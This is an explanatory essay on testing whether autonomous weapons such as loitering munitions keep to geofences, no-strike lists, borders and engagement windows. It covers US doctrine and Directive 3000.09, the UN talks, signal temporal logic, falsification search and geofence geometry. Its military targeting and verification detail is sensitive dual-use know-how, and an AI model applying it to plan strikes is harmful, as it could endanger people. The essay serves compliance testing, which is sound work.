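# Geofences, No-Strike Lists and Engagement Windows as Testable Failure Conditions for Autonomous Weapons

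## Limits of place and time on a strike, and how a rule becomes a test

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, picks out targets and attacks them without further action by an operator. Warships have carried guns that work this way against incoming missiles since about 1980. The loitering munition is a harder case. This small aircraft carries a warhead and circles over an area, looks for a target and then dives on it, perhaps an hour after launch and with no radio link to the people who launched it.

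The people who send out an autonomous weapon cannot know what it will find, so they set an area where it may strike, places it must never strike, lines it must not cross and a time when its authority to strike ends. Engineers call a limit on place a geofence when the machine enforces it by comparing its position with a stored map. The period in which the weapon may strike is its engagement window.

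Limits like these are unusually useful to weapons testers because they can be checked by arithmetic. If the permitted area ends at 10,000 m east and a warhead lands at 10,040 m, subtraction shows that it landed 40 m outside, whereas deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer takes judgement. A computer can do the subtraction for thousands of simulated flights and pick out the ones that went wrong. Boundary violations may still be harder to find than this suggests, because someone must first decide what has to stay on the permitted side of the line, and military definitions differ on what that is.

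### What the military terms restrict

A weapon near a boundary can fly over it, hit something beyond it, or land short of it and send blast and fragments across. A limit may apply to the weapon's flight, its strike or its effects, so two limits that look identical on a map may restrict different things.

The no-strike list is a register of places and organisations that the law of war or a force's own rules protect, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. US joint doctrine prohibits attacks on an entry while it stays protected. A hospital can lose its protection if, for instance, enemy troops fire from it and ignore a warning. The list also restricts the effects of nearby strikes, but by degree. When a planner wants to hit a lawful target next to a listed building, a collateral damage estimate predicts the harm to the building, and the size of the predicted harm determines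 how senior an officer must approve the attack. The list does not restrict flight, so an armed drone may fly over a hospital for any length of time.

The restricted target list contains lawful military targets to which a commander has attached conditions. The commander might prohibit attacks in daylight, allow only a small warhead, or delay a strike on an enemy headquarters whose communications are worth intercepting. The list restricts how and when a strike may happen, and sometimes its effects, but like the no-strike list, it does not restrict flight. In a test, a no-strike entry becomes an absolute prohibition, whereas a restricted target becomes a prohibition that applies unless its conditions are met, so the simulation has to represent those conditions.

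A no-fire area is a zone that a commander draws, into which neither fires nor their effects may go. Doctrine allows two exceptions. The headquarters that set up the area may approve a particular mission inside it, and a friendly unit attacked from within may fire back in self-defense. Aircraft may still cross the area. The no-fire area is stricter than the no-strike list on one point, because it restricts effects as much as strikes. A shell that lands outside but sends any fragments inside breaks the rule.

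A kill box is a block of airspace and the ground beneath it. While it is active, aircrews may attack ground targets inside it without further coordination with the commander who established it. One type extends this permission to artillery and other surface weapons. The kill box is the only one of the five terms that also governs flight, because it includes an airspace measure that sets where and at what height other aircraft may fly. All other limits on strikes still apply inside it, so attacking a clinic there is just as forbidden as it is elsewhere.

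Unit boundaries are the lines between the areas of neighbouring ground forces. A unit may fire freely on its own side, but needs its neighbour's agreement before it fires across the line or lets effects fall there. The boundary restricts strikes, their effects and troop movement, while separate airspace measures govern the flight of aircraft. Because this limit also has an exception when the neighbour agrees, a test of it needs a record of the message giving that agreement.

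National borders are stricter than all of these. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a state has sovereignty over the air above its territory, so a weapon that crosses a border and returns without hitting anything may still have caused an international incident.

For testing, all of these limits reduce to two kinds of zone. A keep-in area is one that something must stay inside, and a keep-out area is one that it must stay outside. The difficulty is deciding whether that "something" is the aircraft, the point of impact or the whole circle of effects. A tester who chooses wrongly will write a formula that correctly describes the wrong event.

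### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Lists and zones apply to particular operations. The general American requirement that autonomous weapons respect such limits comes from Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included only a time limit. Systems were to complete an engagement within the timeframe the commander and operator intended. If they could not, they were to stop or check with a human operator before continuing.

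The rewritten version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added a geographic limit. Systems must now complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, consistent with commander and operator intentions. Under the fallback, which is almost unchanged, a system that cannot comply must terminate the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing.

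Three features of that short clause matter to a tester. First, it covers *completing* an engagement, so on the natural reading, a weapon that begins its dive inside the window but hits after the window has closed has failed. Second, the duty to stop or ask begins when the system becomes unable to finish within its limits, which is before it breaks them. Third, the standard is what the commander and operator intended. Someone has to turn "the ridge, this morning" into a polygon and two clock times, and the weapon then follows those limits, so it can obey every stored rule and still strike where no one wanted a strike.

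The same paragraph of the directive requires verification and realistic trials to give enough confidence that systems will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testing a geofence only in calm weather with a clean satellite signal is therefore not sufficient. The Pentagon's research and engineering chief oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of such a weapon that is not AI, and a polygon with a time window is a very concrete requirement. The directive doesn't specify the polygon or how often a weapon may violate these limits, but the same office is responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

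The directive's text may be about to change, or may have changed already. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, dated the latest revision to January 2023. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording is the latest that one can quote with confidence.

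### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and safeguards the law of war, has called since May 2021 for international rules that would apply to everyone. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the rest, partly through limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use. The reasoning is that an officer can judge an attack whose place and time are roughly known, but the longer a weapon roams and the wider the area it covers, the less the scene below it resembles the one the officer had in mind at launch. Commenting in August 2026 on a draft from the UN talks, ICRC (2026) defended the draft's description of autonomous weapons and its list of prohibitions.

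The talks took place in a Group of Governmental Experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group was discussing limits of time and scope well before 2026. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a 2023 report in which the group said states should limit the types of targets and "the duration and scope of operations".

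By the end of 2025 the wording had become more exact, and several clauses in the chair's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), read almost like a specification for a geofence. Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it may carry out alone. They should limit its operation to "a defined perimeter". The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in good time, or else it should be able to destroy or disable itself. The draft also calls for realistic simulations in testing.

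The perimeter clause applies to the *operation* of the weapon, which seems to include its flight, and that would make it stricter than most of the US doctrinal measures. But the draft uses "should" throughout, and it carried the usual warning that no provision had reached consensus until the whole text had.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a difficult last week. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate complained a few days later that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) made a similar complaint but judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating.

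It is unclear whether the limits on duration and perimeter survived that week. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions control and human judgement, risk mitigation and accountability, but does not mention limits on time or area. The clause on mission parameters more likely survived, because Turkey was still interpreting it hours before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record its understanding that paragraph 36D still allows a weapon to act autonomously "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". That reading also fits a geofence, where people set the limits and the weapon acts on its own inside them.

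Paragraph 25 of the adopted text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers this combination can change from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. If the no-strike list is on a ground server and the warhead is on a drone, a simulation of the drone alone would miss every failure that begins with an outdated copy of the list.

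At their review conference in Geneva, the treaty's 128 parties agreed early on 21 November to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Most states want binding rules, but the United States and Russia are reluctant. Russia had already told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of control. So at the end of 2026 no treaty fixes how long or over how wide an area an autonomous weapon may search for targets. The general law of war applies, and national policy and the commander's orders set the actual numbers.

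### An invented mission

The worked examples all use the same orders, with round numbers. A commander sends one loitering munition to look for vehicles in a rectangular area. Positions are in metres east and north of the rectangle's south-west corner, and times are in seconds from the start of the engagement window.

| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Authorised area | 0 to 10,000 m east, 0 to 6,000 m north |
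| Clinic on the no-strike list | Square with 100 m sides, centre at (7,000, 3,000) |
| National border | North–south line at 10,400 m east |
| Engagement window | 0 to 2,400 s |
| Dive, from commitment to impact | 25 s |
| Effects radius | 150 m |

The effects radius is the distance from a detonation within which the chance of injury or damage exceeds a chosen threshold. It depends on fragments and blast, but for now we assume it is 150 m.

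The clinic stands well inside the authorised area, so a weapon that stores only the rectangle could hit the clinic and record the strike as lawful. The border is 400 m beyond the rectangle's eastern edge, so a weapon drifting east leaves its strike area long before it enters another country. The dive takes 25 s, so a weapon that commits at 2,390 s hits at 2,415 s, 15 s after its authority ends.

### From a flight to a number

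A test examines a trace, which is the time-stamped record of one mission. Each line gives a time, a position and a mode (circling, diving, returning), and the trace also marks the release and the impact. Release is the moment an aircraft drops or launches a weapon or, for a loitering munition, the moment it commits to its dive. A simulator can record the weapon's true position, but a real weapon's log contains only its navigation system's estimate, which can differ substantially from the true position.

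A trace also records position only at intervals. At 30 m/s, a munition travels 300 m between samples taken ten seconds apart, so it could cross the clinic without the trace showing it. The sampling interval has to be short enough to catch a munition crossing the smallest zone on the map.

A program can check a trace against a rule only if the rule is written in a language that leaves no room for interpretation. The usual choice is signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004 for checking measured quantities that change over time. An STL rule joins simple comparisons, such as "the distance to the eastern edge is at least zero", with a few operators. "Always" means at every moment in an interval. "Eventually" means at one or more moments in the interval, so "eventually within 10 seconds" sets a deadline. "Implies" is the "if … then" of ordinary logic,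 so "diving implies inside the area" fails only when the weapon is diving outside the area. "Until" means that a condition must hold up to the moment something else happens.

A bare pass or fail would be enough for a verdict. It is not much help to a program that is hunting for failures, because a weapon that stayed 3,000 m inside its area and one that stayed 3 m inside get the same mark. STL rules therefore come with a second way of reading them, called robustness, which gives a number. It is positive when the trace keeps the rule, negative when the trace breaks it, and its size shows by how much. (Exactly zero is a borderline case.) The calculation needs little more than minimum and maximum:

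| Rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
| a measured quantity is at least zero | the quantity itself |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| A implies B | the larger of (minus A) and B |
| always A | the minimum of A over the interval |
| eventually A | the maximum of A over the interval |

Whether something *always* stays inside depends on its worst moment, so the program takes the minimum over time. Getting inside *eventually* requires only one good moment, so the program takes the maximum. The line for "implies" follows from the others, since "if A then B" means "either not A, or B".

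Three samples from the invented mission show how this works. The munition is near the eastern edge of the rectangle, roughly halfway up, so only the distance to that edge matters. That distance is 10,000 minus the munition's east position, which is positive inside the rectangle and negative outside. Measuring the distance to a whole zone, with corners and holes, takes more care. Whether the munition is diving is a yes-or-no value with no natural size, and a common convention scores yes as plus infinity and no as minus infinity.

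| Time | East position | Distance inside the edge | Diving? | "Diving implies inside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 s | 9,880 m | +120 m | no | +∞ |
| 610 s | 10,040 m | −40 m | no | +∞ |
| 620 s | 9,940 m | +60 m | yes | +60 m |

The value of "always inside the area" is the minimum of the third column, −40, so the munition broke that rule by 40 m. The value of "eventually inside the area" is the maximum of the same column, +120, so that rule holds. The value of "always, diving implies inside" is the minimum of the last column, +60, so that rule also holds.

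The same flight therefore breaks a limit on flight but keeps a limit on strikes, and the two formulas differ by a single word. The munition complied with the limit if the commander meant the rectangle as a kill box, which restricts only the attack, but violated it if the commander meant the "defined perimeter" of the UN draft. Computation can't determine which the commander meant. The munition stayed well clear of the border, at distances of 520, 360 and 460 m, so the minimum is 360 m.

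The infinities in the last column give a search program too little information. If the munition never dives during a flight, the rule scores plus infinity throughout. That score is correct, because the weapon attacked nothing outside its area, but it doesn't show how close the flight came to breaking the rule. Mixed units cause another problem. If testers use "and" to join a rule about metres to a rule about seconds, the program may compare 60 m with 15 s and report 15, the smaller number, as if both were on the same scale. Testers either score such rules separately or first divide each score by a typical size, in which case the result depends partly on the sizes they chose.

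The directive's fallback clause can also be translated into STL, which shows how much the English leaves open. A loose version would require that whenever the weapon cannot finish within its limits, it ends the engagement or receives operator input within 10 seconds (an invented figure, since the directive gives none). A munition could continue its attack for nine seconds and still satisfy that formula. But the clause requires operator input *before* the weapon continues, so a closer version uses "until": once the weapon cannot finish within its limits, it does not continue the engagement until an operator has responded, and if no operator ever responds, it never continues. In the invented mission, this requirement takes effect just after 2,375 s for a munition that has not yet committed, because a 25 s dive begun any later cannot end by 2,400 s.

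### Searching for a violation

Falsification uses a simulator and a robustness number to search for inputs that make a system break a stated rule. The inputs are disturbances that the tester lets a program vary within set ranges, such as wind, navigation error, the target's movements or lost messages. The program picks a combination, the simulator simulates the mission and records a trace, and the formula turns the trace into a number that the program uses to choose the next combination. The program stops when the number goes negative or when it reaches its simulation limit.

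Suppose the rule is that the munition never crosses the border, and the program may vary the strength of a wind from the west. The munition comes within 310 m of the border at a wind speed of 5 m/s and within 140 m at 10 m/s. Both flights obey the rule, so pass/fail results alone would not show a tester where to look next. Because robustness falls as the wind strengthens, the program tries a stronger wind, and at 15 m/s the munition ends up 20 m over the border. (These figures are also invented, and real responses are seldom so smooth.) The program returns a particular flight in particular weather, which an engineer can replay and analyze.

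A search that finds no violation is much harder to interpret than one that does. The weapon may keep to its limits, the search may have stopped too early, or the tester may not have allowed for winds strong enough to carry the munition into the next country.

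## Turning zones and borders into measured distances

The worked example had only one edge that mattered, so one subtraction gave the munition's distance from it. Real zones have corners, holes and ceilings, and planners usually store them as lists of latitudes and longitudes. To score a flight against such a zone, a program needs the signed distance at each instant. This is the distance in metres from the munition to the zone's edge, positive on the permitted side and negative on the forbidden side.

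### From latitude and longitude to metres

A degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator and nothing at the poles, so degrees are a poor unit of distance. The program first projects the zone's corners and the munition's position onto a flat plane. NASA's geofencing systems use the orthographic projection, which rests a plane against the globe at one point and moves every nearby position straight onto it. If R is the earth's radius, φ₀ and λ₀ are the latitude and longitude of the point of contact, and φ and λ are those of the munition, then its position in metres east (x) and north (y) is:

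x = R cos φ sin(λ − λ₀)

y = R (cos φ₀ sin φ − sin φ₀ cos φ cos(λ − λ₀))

Drawing a geofence on a flat map shifts its edges, because a straight line between two corners on the map differs slightly from the shortest path between them over the curved earth. *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges* (Neeley and Narkawicz, 2017) proves that, for a spherical earth, the two lines stay within 4 mm of each other on the plane if both corners are within 5 nautical miles (9 km) of the point where the plane touches the earth. At 100 nautical miles the bound is 30.5 m. For WGS84, the slightly flattened model of the earth that GPS uses, the paper estimates gaps of 26 cm at 10 nautical miles and 37 m at 100. The gap is much smaller for short edges, and for edges of 15 nautical miles it stayed within about half a metre even 100 nautical miles from the point of contact.

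The rectangle in the invented mission is too small for any of this to matter. If the point of contact is at the rectangle's centre, their estimates imply an error of about 2 cm. The crudest projection, which plots degrees on a grid, would move the 10 km edges by roughly 4 m, and more at high latitudes.

The shortest path between two stored points doesn't always follow the actual border, though. Much of the border between the United States and Canada follows the 49th parallel, which is not the shortest path between two points on it. If a database stored that border as points 100 km apart, the shortest path between neighbouring points would bulge about 225 m into Canada. Storing more points along the parallel shrinks this error.

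### Inside or outside

The program must then decide whether the munition is inside the polygon. Ray casting draws a line from the munition in a fixed direction and counts the edges it crosses. The munition is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even, because each crossing takes the line from one side of the boundary to the other. The method can give the wrong answer when the line passes very close to a corner, where a tiny error can add or lose a crossing.

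The winding number is the number of times the polygon goes round the munition. The program puts the munition at the origin and follows the polygon's edges anticlockwise. It adds 1 each time an edge crosses the north, east, south or west axis anticlockwise, and subtracts 1 for each clockwise crossing. If the total is zero, the munition is outside the polygon.

The clinic restricts strikes but not flight, so suppose the commander also closes the airspace over a helicopter pad, a square with 100 m sides centred at (3,000, 2,000). When the munition is over the centre, each side of the pad crosses one axis anticlockwise and the total is 4. When the munition is 200 m east of the centre, the pad's east side crosses the west axis clockwise, its west side crosses it anticlockwise, and the total is 0.

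### The nearest edge and the sign

Neither method gives a distance. For that, the program finds the closest point on every edge and keeps the shortest result. If an edge runs from A to B and the munition is at P, the position of the closest point along the edge is:

t = (P − A) · (B − A) / |B − A|²

The value is 0 at A and 1 at B. If it is below 0, the closest point is A, and if it is above 1, the closest point is B. The inside-or-outside test then determines the sign of the distance, which is positive inside a keep-in area or outside a keep-out area.

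If the munition is at (3,080, 2,090), it is 30 m east and 40 m north of the pad's north-east corner. That corner is the closest point on the pad, so the signed distance is +50 m.

A common shortcut avoids the geometry. *FADS* (Pant, Li and colleagues, 2021), a planning framework for city drones, describes a rectangular no-fly zone as four comparisons joined by "and", one for each side, with "not" in front. Under the usual scoring rules, a munition outside the pad then scores the larger of its distances past the sides, here 40 m. The score always has the right sign, but it understates the distance when the munition is off a corner.

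If an area has a dent, measuring to the infinite line through an edge can give the wrong distance. Suppose the authorised area loses its north-east corner, everything both east of 8,000 m and north of 4,000 m, and becomes an L. A munition at (8,000, 1,000) is still inside, and its nearest edge is 1,000 m to the south. But the line through the new edge at 8,000 m east also passes through the munition, which gives a distance of zero. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, therefore measure to the infinite line only for keep-in areas without dents. For dented areas and all keep-out areas, they measure to the edge itself.

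A hole is a keep-out area inside a keep-in area, and the combined distance is the smaller of the two distances. NASA's prototype geofence, Safeguard, works this way. According to Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, it accepts one keep-in area per flight and any number of keep-out areas within it, each a polygon with a floor and a ceiling.

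A munition is inside a keep-in area only if it is inside the polygon, above the floor and below the ceiling, so the program takes the smallest of the three distances. It is outside a keep-out area if it is outside the polygon, below the floor or above the ceiling, so the program takes the largest. If the helicopter pad has a ceiling of 300 m, a munition 20 m inside the square at a height of 350 m scores +50 m and has broken no rule.

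### One number for many zones

The munition must stay out of every keep-out area, so the program takes the minimum over all of them. That minimum is the correct answer to "did it stay out of everything?", but it discards most of what a tester would want to know. Suppose the commander also closes the air over an airfield and a radio mast:

| Lowest signed distance | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
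| Airfield | −30 m | −30 m |
| Helicopter pad | +400 m | −25 m |
| Radio mast | +900 m | −10 m |
| Minimum | −30 m | −30 m |

Flight A clipped one zone and flight B entered all three, yet they get the same score. If an engineer fixed the faults over the pad and the mast, flight B's score wouldn't change.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, call this masking. They propose averaging the violations instead, in a way that keeps the score negative whenever any rule fails. Before their scaling, flight A would get −10 and flight B about −22. But adding zones that a flight doesn't violate dilutes the average. If the map had 97 more keep-out areas, all far away, flight A's score would improve to −0.3 for the same flight. Keeping a separate score for each zone is less elegant but loses no information.

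The minimum also favours big zones. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026), which describes a monitor for restricted airspace, uses the size of a negative score to measure how severe a violation is, but this is doubtful when zones differ in size. The centre of the helicopter pad is only 50 m from its edges, so no flight can score below −50 m there. If a munition flies directly over the pad and also strays 60 m into the airfield, the minimum is −60 m and comes from the airfield.

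### Strict and tolerant flight rules

Signed distances keep the flight rules short. Below, d_in is the signed distance for the keep-in area, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the signed distances for the keep-out areas.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stay in | always (d_in ≥ 0) |
| Stay out | always (d₁ ≥ 0 and d₂ ≥ 0 and …) |
| Stay out, tolerant | for each zone k: always (d_k < 0 implies eventually within 10 s d_k ≥ 0) |

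These rules apply for the whole flight. Zones that switch on and off need time conditions as well.

The two strict rules permit no excursion, however short. A tester would choose them where even one second on the wrong side is harmful. In one such case, in August 2010, an American MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington. Dill and colleagues use the incident to show why geofence failures can be catastrophic.

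The tolerant rule permits an entry as long as the vehicle is out again within the limit. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Falsification Methods on the UxAS System*, used this form, with a limit of 10 seconds, on planning software from the US Air Force. It suits a large zone whose edge already includes a safety margin, where a gust may push the vehicle across for a moment and a strict rule would fill the results with trivial failures. Here is a munition clipping the airfield:

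| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance outside (m) | +20 | −10 | −30 | −15 | +10 | +35 | +60 |

The strict score is −30 m. For the tolerant score, the program finds the best distance in the 10 seconds after each moment, then takes the lowest of those values. The best distance is +35 m from 0 s and +60 m from 2 s, and it keeps rising after that if the munition keeps flying away. The tolerant score is therefore +35 m, and the flight passes. Because the score is in metres and the limit is in seconds, the score doesn't show that the munition used about 6 of its 10 seconds.

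The time limit can easily be so long that the rule has no effect. At 30 m/s the munition crosses the 100 m helicopter pad in just over 3 seconds, so with a 10-second limit it could fly over the pad on every circuit and still pass the test. The limit has to be shorter than the time needed to cross the smallest zone. Tuncali and colleagues left the choice of value to future work, and a commander is unlikely to specify one in an order.

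Repeated entries are another loophole. A munition that repeatedly spends 9 seconds inside the zone and 1 second outside never breaks the 10-second rule, even if it spends 2,160 s of the 2,400 s window inside. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the total time for which a condition holds. With it, a tester can require the munition to be outside for at least 45 of any 60 seconds, which this flight would fail.

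The record must also continue for 10 seconds after the last moment the rule covers. If the simulation stops while the munition is inside, the program cannot determine whether the munition would have left in time.

A test can use both strict and tolerant rules. Safeguard draws two lines on the permitted side of each hard boundary. Crossing the line farther from the boundary triggers a warning. Safeguard can cut the motors at the nearer line, which is as far from the boundary as the drone could travel without power. A tester could apply the tolerant rule to the warning line, which the drone may cross briefly while it turns away, and the strict rule to the hard boundary.

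### Borders

A border is a line, so it has no inside. It gets its sign from a direction. If the program follows the border from point A to point B, the quantity

(x_B − x_A)(y_P − y_A) − (y_B − y_A)(x_P − x_A)

is positive when the munition, at P, is to the left of the line and negative when it is to the right. Dividing by the length from A to B gives metres. The border in the invented mission runs north at 10,400 m east, with home on the left, so a munition at 9,880 m east gets +520 m, as before. If someone enters the same points from north to south, every sign flips, and a munition safely at home scores −520 m.

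Where a border bends, extending one stretch as a straight line can cut through home territory. A safer method is to close the border into a large polygon that contains the home side, with the added edges so far away that they can never be the nearest edge.

Call the signed distance from the border b. "Never fly across" is then:

always (b ≥ 0)

This is strictly a rule about where the munition is, so a munition launched from the wrong side breaks it at once without crossing anything. Crossing is a property of the path, because the order of positions matters. A munition that crosses and comes back within 30 seconds satisfies:

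b ≥ 0 at the start, and eventually (b < 0 and eventually within 30 s b ≥ 0)

Suppose samples 10 seconds apart give b as 120, 30, −20 and 45 m. The first formula scores −20 m because the munition was over the border at the third sample. The second scores +20 m, where a positive score means the munition crossed the border and returned. If the last value were −60 m instead of 45 m, the second formula would score −20 m because the munition never came back. The second formula only classifies incidents, and a brief crossing still violates the first formula.

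Whether a strike crosses the border depends on where the warhead lands. A drone can drop a bomb that lands abroad without leaving its own side, or it can cross the border, return and hit a lawful target on its own side. A loitering munition carries its warhead to the target, so it can't strike across a border without crossing it. The formula for strikes must include the release and impact events.

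### Mismatched datums and coarse samples

Even correct formulas give wrong distances if their coordinates use different datums. A datum is the model of the earth that coordinates refer to, so the same latitude and longitude mark different spots under different datums. Japan's old Tokyo datum differs from WGS84 by roughly 400 m around Tokyo. If the list of protected sites used one and the munition's navigation used the other, the munition could hit the 100 m wide clinic in the invented mission while the trace showed it about 350 m outside. Heights can also be mismatched, because GPS receivers measure from the WGS84 surface and most maps measure from sea level. The two can differ by as much as 100 m, enough to put a munition on the wrong side of a ceiling.

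Sampling causes a different kind of error. Besides passing right over a small zone between samples, a fast vehicle can cut a corner. At 60 m/s, with one sample a second, it travels 60 m unobserved. Suppose it crosses the north-east corner of the helicopter pad diagonally, and the two nearest samples fall evenly on either side:

| Time | Position relative to the corner | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|
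| 0 s | 32.4 m west, 10 m north | +10 m |
| 0.5 s | 11.2 m west, 11.2 m south | −11.2 m |
| 1 s | 10 m east, 32.4 m south | +10 m |

The trace holds only the first and last rows, so the score under the strict rule is +10 m, even though the flight went 11 m into the zone. Even when a sample falls inside the zone, the score can understate how far the vehicle entered. A vehicle that flies straight over the centre of the pad reaches −50 m, but if the nearest samples are 30 m either side of the centre, the lowest value in the trace is −20 m.

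The signed distance can't change faster than the vehicle moves, and no moment is more than half a second from a sample, so the true minimum is at most 30 m below the lowest sample. If every sample is at least +30 m, the vehicle stayed out of the zone. Sampling ten times a second reduces the required margin to 3 m.

Another remedy is to check the whole straight line between samples. NASA's *PolyCARP*, an open-source library of polygon algorithms, includes a test for whether a point moving along straight segments hits a polygon. This catches the cut corner above. It can still miss a small incursion when the vehicle is turning, because the true path bulges beyond the straight line, by about 2 m for a 60 m segment on a turn with a radius of 200 m.

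Pant and colleagues take a third approach for planned flights. They limit speed and acceleration, sample the path every 0.05 s, and require a positive margin at each sample. They prove that this is enough to ensure the flight also follows the rule between samples.

### Rounding, and what NASA proved

Computers store most measurements to about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. That is far more precise than any navigation system, but the inside-or-outside test depends on whether numbers are above or below zero, and rounding can change the answer. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a point almost exactly on a polygon's edge. The point's winding number is 0 in exact arithmetic, which means it is outside, but the computer gets 4 and classifies it as inside.

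That error hardly matters to a signed distance, which moves from slightly above zero to slightly below. But they also found that the count for a single edge can be wrong when the point is some distance from that edge. Researchers suspect that these errors cancel out across different edges, though Moscato and colleagues knew of no proof when they wrote. If the errors did not cancel, a munition 3,000 m inside its area could score −3,000 m.

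Their remedy replaces each comparison with zero by two stricter ones. A number greater than the largest possible rounding error is certainly positive, and a number less than the negative of that error is certainly negative. For anything in between, the program gives a warning instead of an answer. For coordinates up to 1,000 units from the origin, the error in a coordinate difference is less than four trillionths of a unit, so warnings should be rare. They proved, with software that checks every step, that whenever the program gives an answer, exact arithmetic gives the same one. The proof assumes that a winding number of zero means outside. Earlier work had shown only that this method agrees with another algorithm.

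*The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) proves that PolyCARP's nearest-edge algorithm never picks an edge when another is closer, provided that the polygon is well formed. This means that its corners run anticlockwise, non-adjacent edges do not nearly touch, and adjacent edges do not meet at a very sharp angle. The paper also proves that the ray-casting routine reports a crossing exactly when the ray meets the edge.

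Those proofs cover the mathematical description. Programmers then translated it by hand into Java, C++ and Python, and the team compared the results on 500 polygons with 200 test points each, finding four bugs. In one, the Java code for finding the nearest edge skipped the polygon's last edge and directed an aircraft to a point almost 700 m away when the correct point was 2 m away. In the invented mission, the same bug could omit the rectangle's western edge, so that a munition 5 m from leaving the area would be given a distance of +3,000 m. After the fixes, the code passed every case.

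Safeguard relies on a similar mixture of proof and testing. Dill and colleagues report proofs for many of its core functions, but these hold only for exact arithmetic. They tested the actual code with a suite of the same size and checked that any point for which the code and the mathematics gave different answers lay very close to an edge.

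## Tying the rule to release and impact

A drone can be allowed to fly over a clinic it must not strike, so a strike rule has to test a specific point on the ground at a specific moment in the attack, rather than the drone's distance from the clinic at every instant. The earlier formula "diving implies inside" picks out the right phase of flight, but it tests the munition's own position. Suppose the munition is circling at 10,200 m east, outside the rectangle but short of the border, when it commits to a truck at 9,700 m east. The formula scores that flight −200 m, even though the truck is 300 m inside the area and the commander ordered this kind of attack.

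### Four moments in an attack

A tester could apply the limit at any of four moments. At each one, the tester checks a different position, and a failure indicates a different cause. The aim point is the spot the weapon is steering towards, which here is the target's position at that instant.

| Event | Position to test | Where to look first if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target selected | Target's position | Recognition software, or the person who designated the target |
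| Release | Aim point | The software or person that authorised the attack, or the stored map |
| Last moment of recall | Predicted impact point | Abort software, the radio link or a slow operator |
| Detonation | Actual impact point | Guidance, fuze, wind or a target that moved |

The last column is about engineering faults. Legal responsibility is a separate question.

The rule applies at release, when the decision to attack is made, and at detonation, when the harm occurs. Selecting a target outside the permitted area is not yet a failure, because a munition that selects a truck there, checks the map and rejects the truck has worked correctly. The munition's own position at release matters only if the orders also restrict where an attack may start.

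### Each rule in two versions

Below, d_in(p) is the signed distance of a point p for the authorised area, and d_k(p) is its signed distance for protected site k.

| Rule | At release | At detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | always (release implies d_in(aim point) ≥ 0) | always (detonation implies d_in(impact point) ≥ 0) |
| No strike, for each site k | always (release implies d_k(aim point) ≥ 0) | always (detonation implies d_k(impact point) ≥ 0) |

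"Release" must be true at only one sample. If the trace records only the mode, a tester can derive the release from it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a monitoring tool whose "rise" operator is true when a condition holds now but didn't hold at the previous sample, so the release is the rise of "diving". If the tester wrote "diving" instead, the rule would test the aim point again at every sample of the dive, and a truck that left the area halfway through would break a rule meant to judge the decision to attack.

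In the following four flights the munition commits at 1,200 s and hits 25 s later. It follows a moving target, and all positions are exact.

| What happens | Rule | Margin at release | Margin at detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck 100 m inside the eastern edge drives east at 8 m/s | Out of bounds | +100 m | −100 m |
| The target is a truck parked 40 m east of the clinic, and the munition drifts 60 m west | No strike | +40 m | −20 m |
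| A truck 60 m outside the eastern edge drives west at 8 m/s | Out of bounds | −60 m | +140 m |
| The munition picks an ambulance 10 m inside the clinic's east wall, and drifts 60 m east | No strike | −10 m | +50 m |

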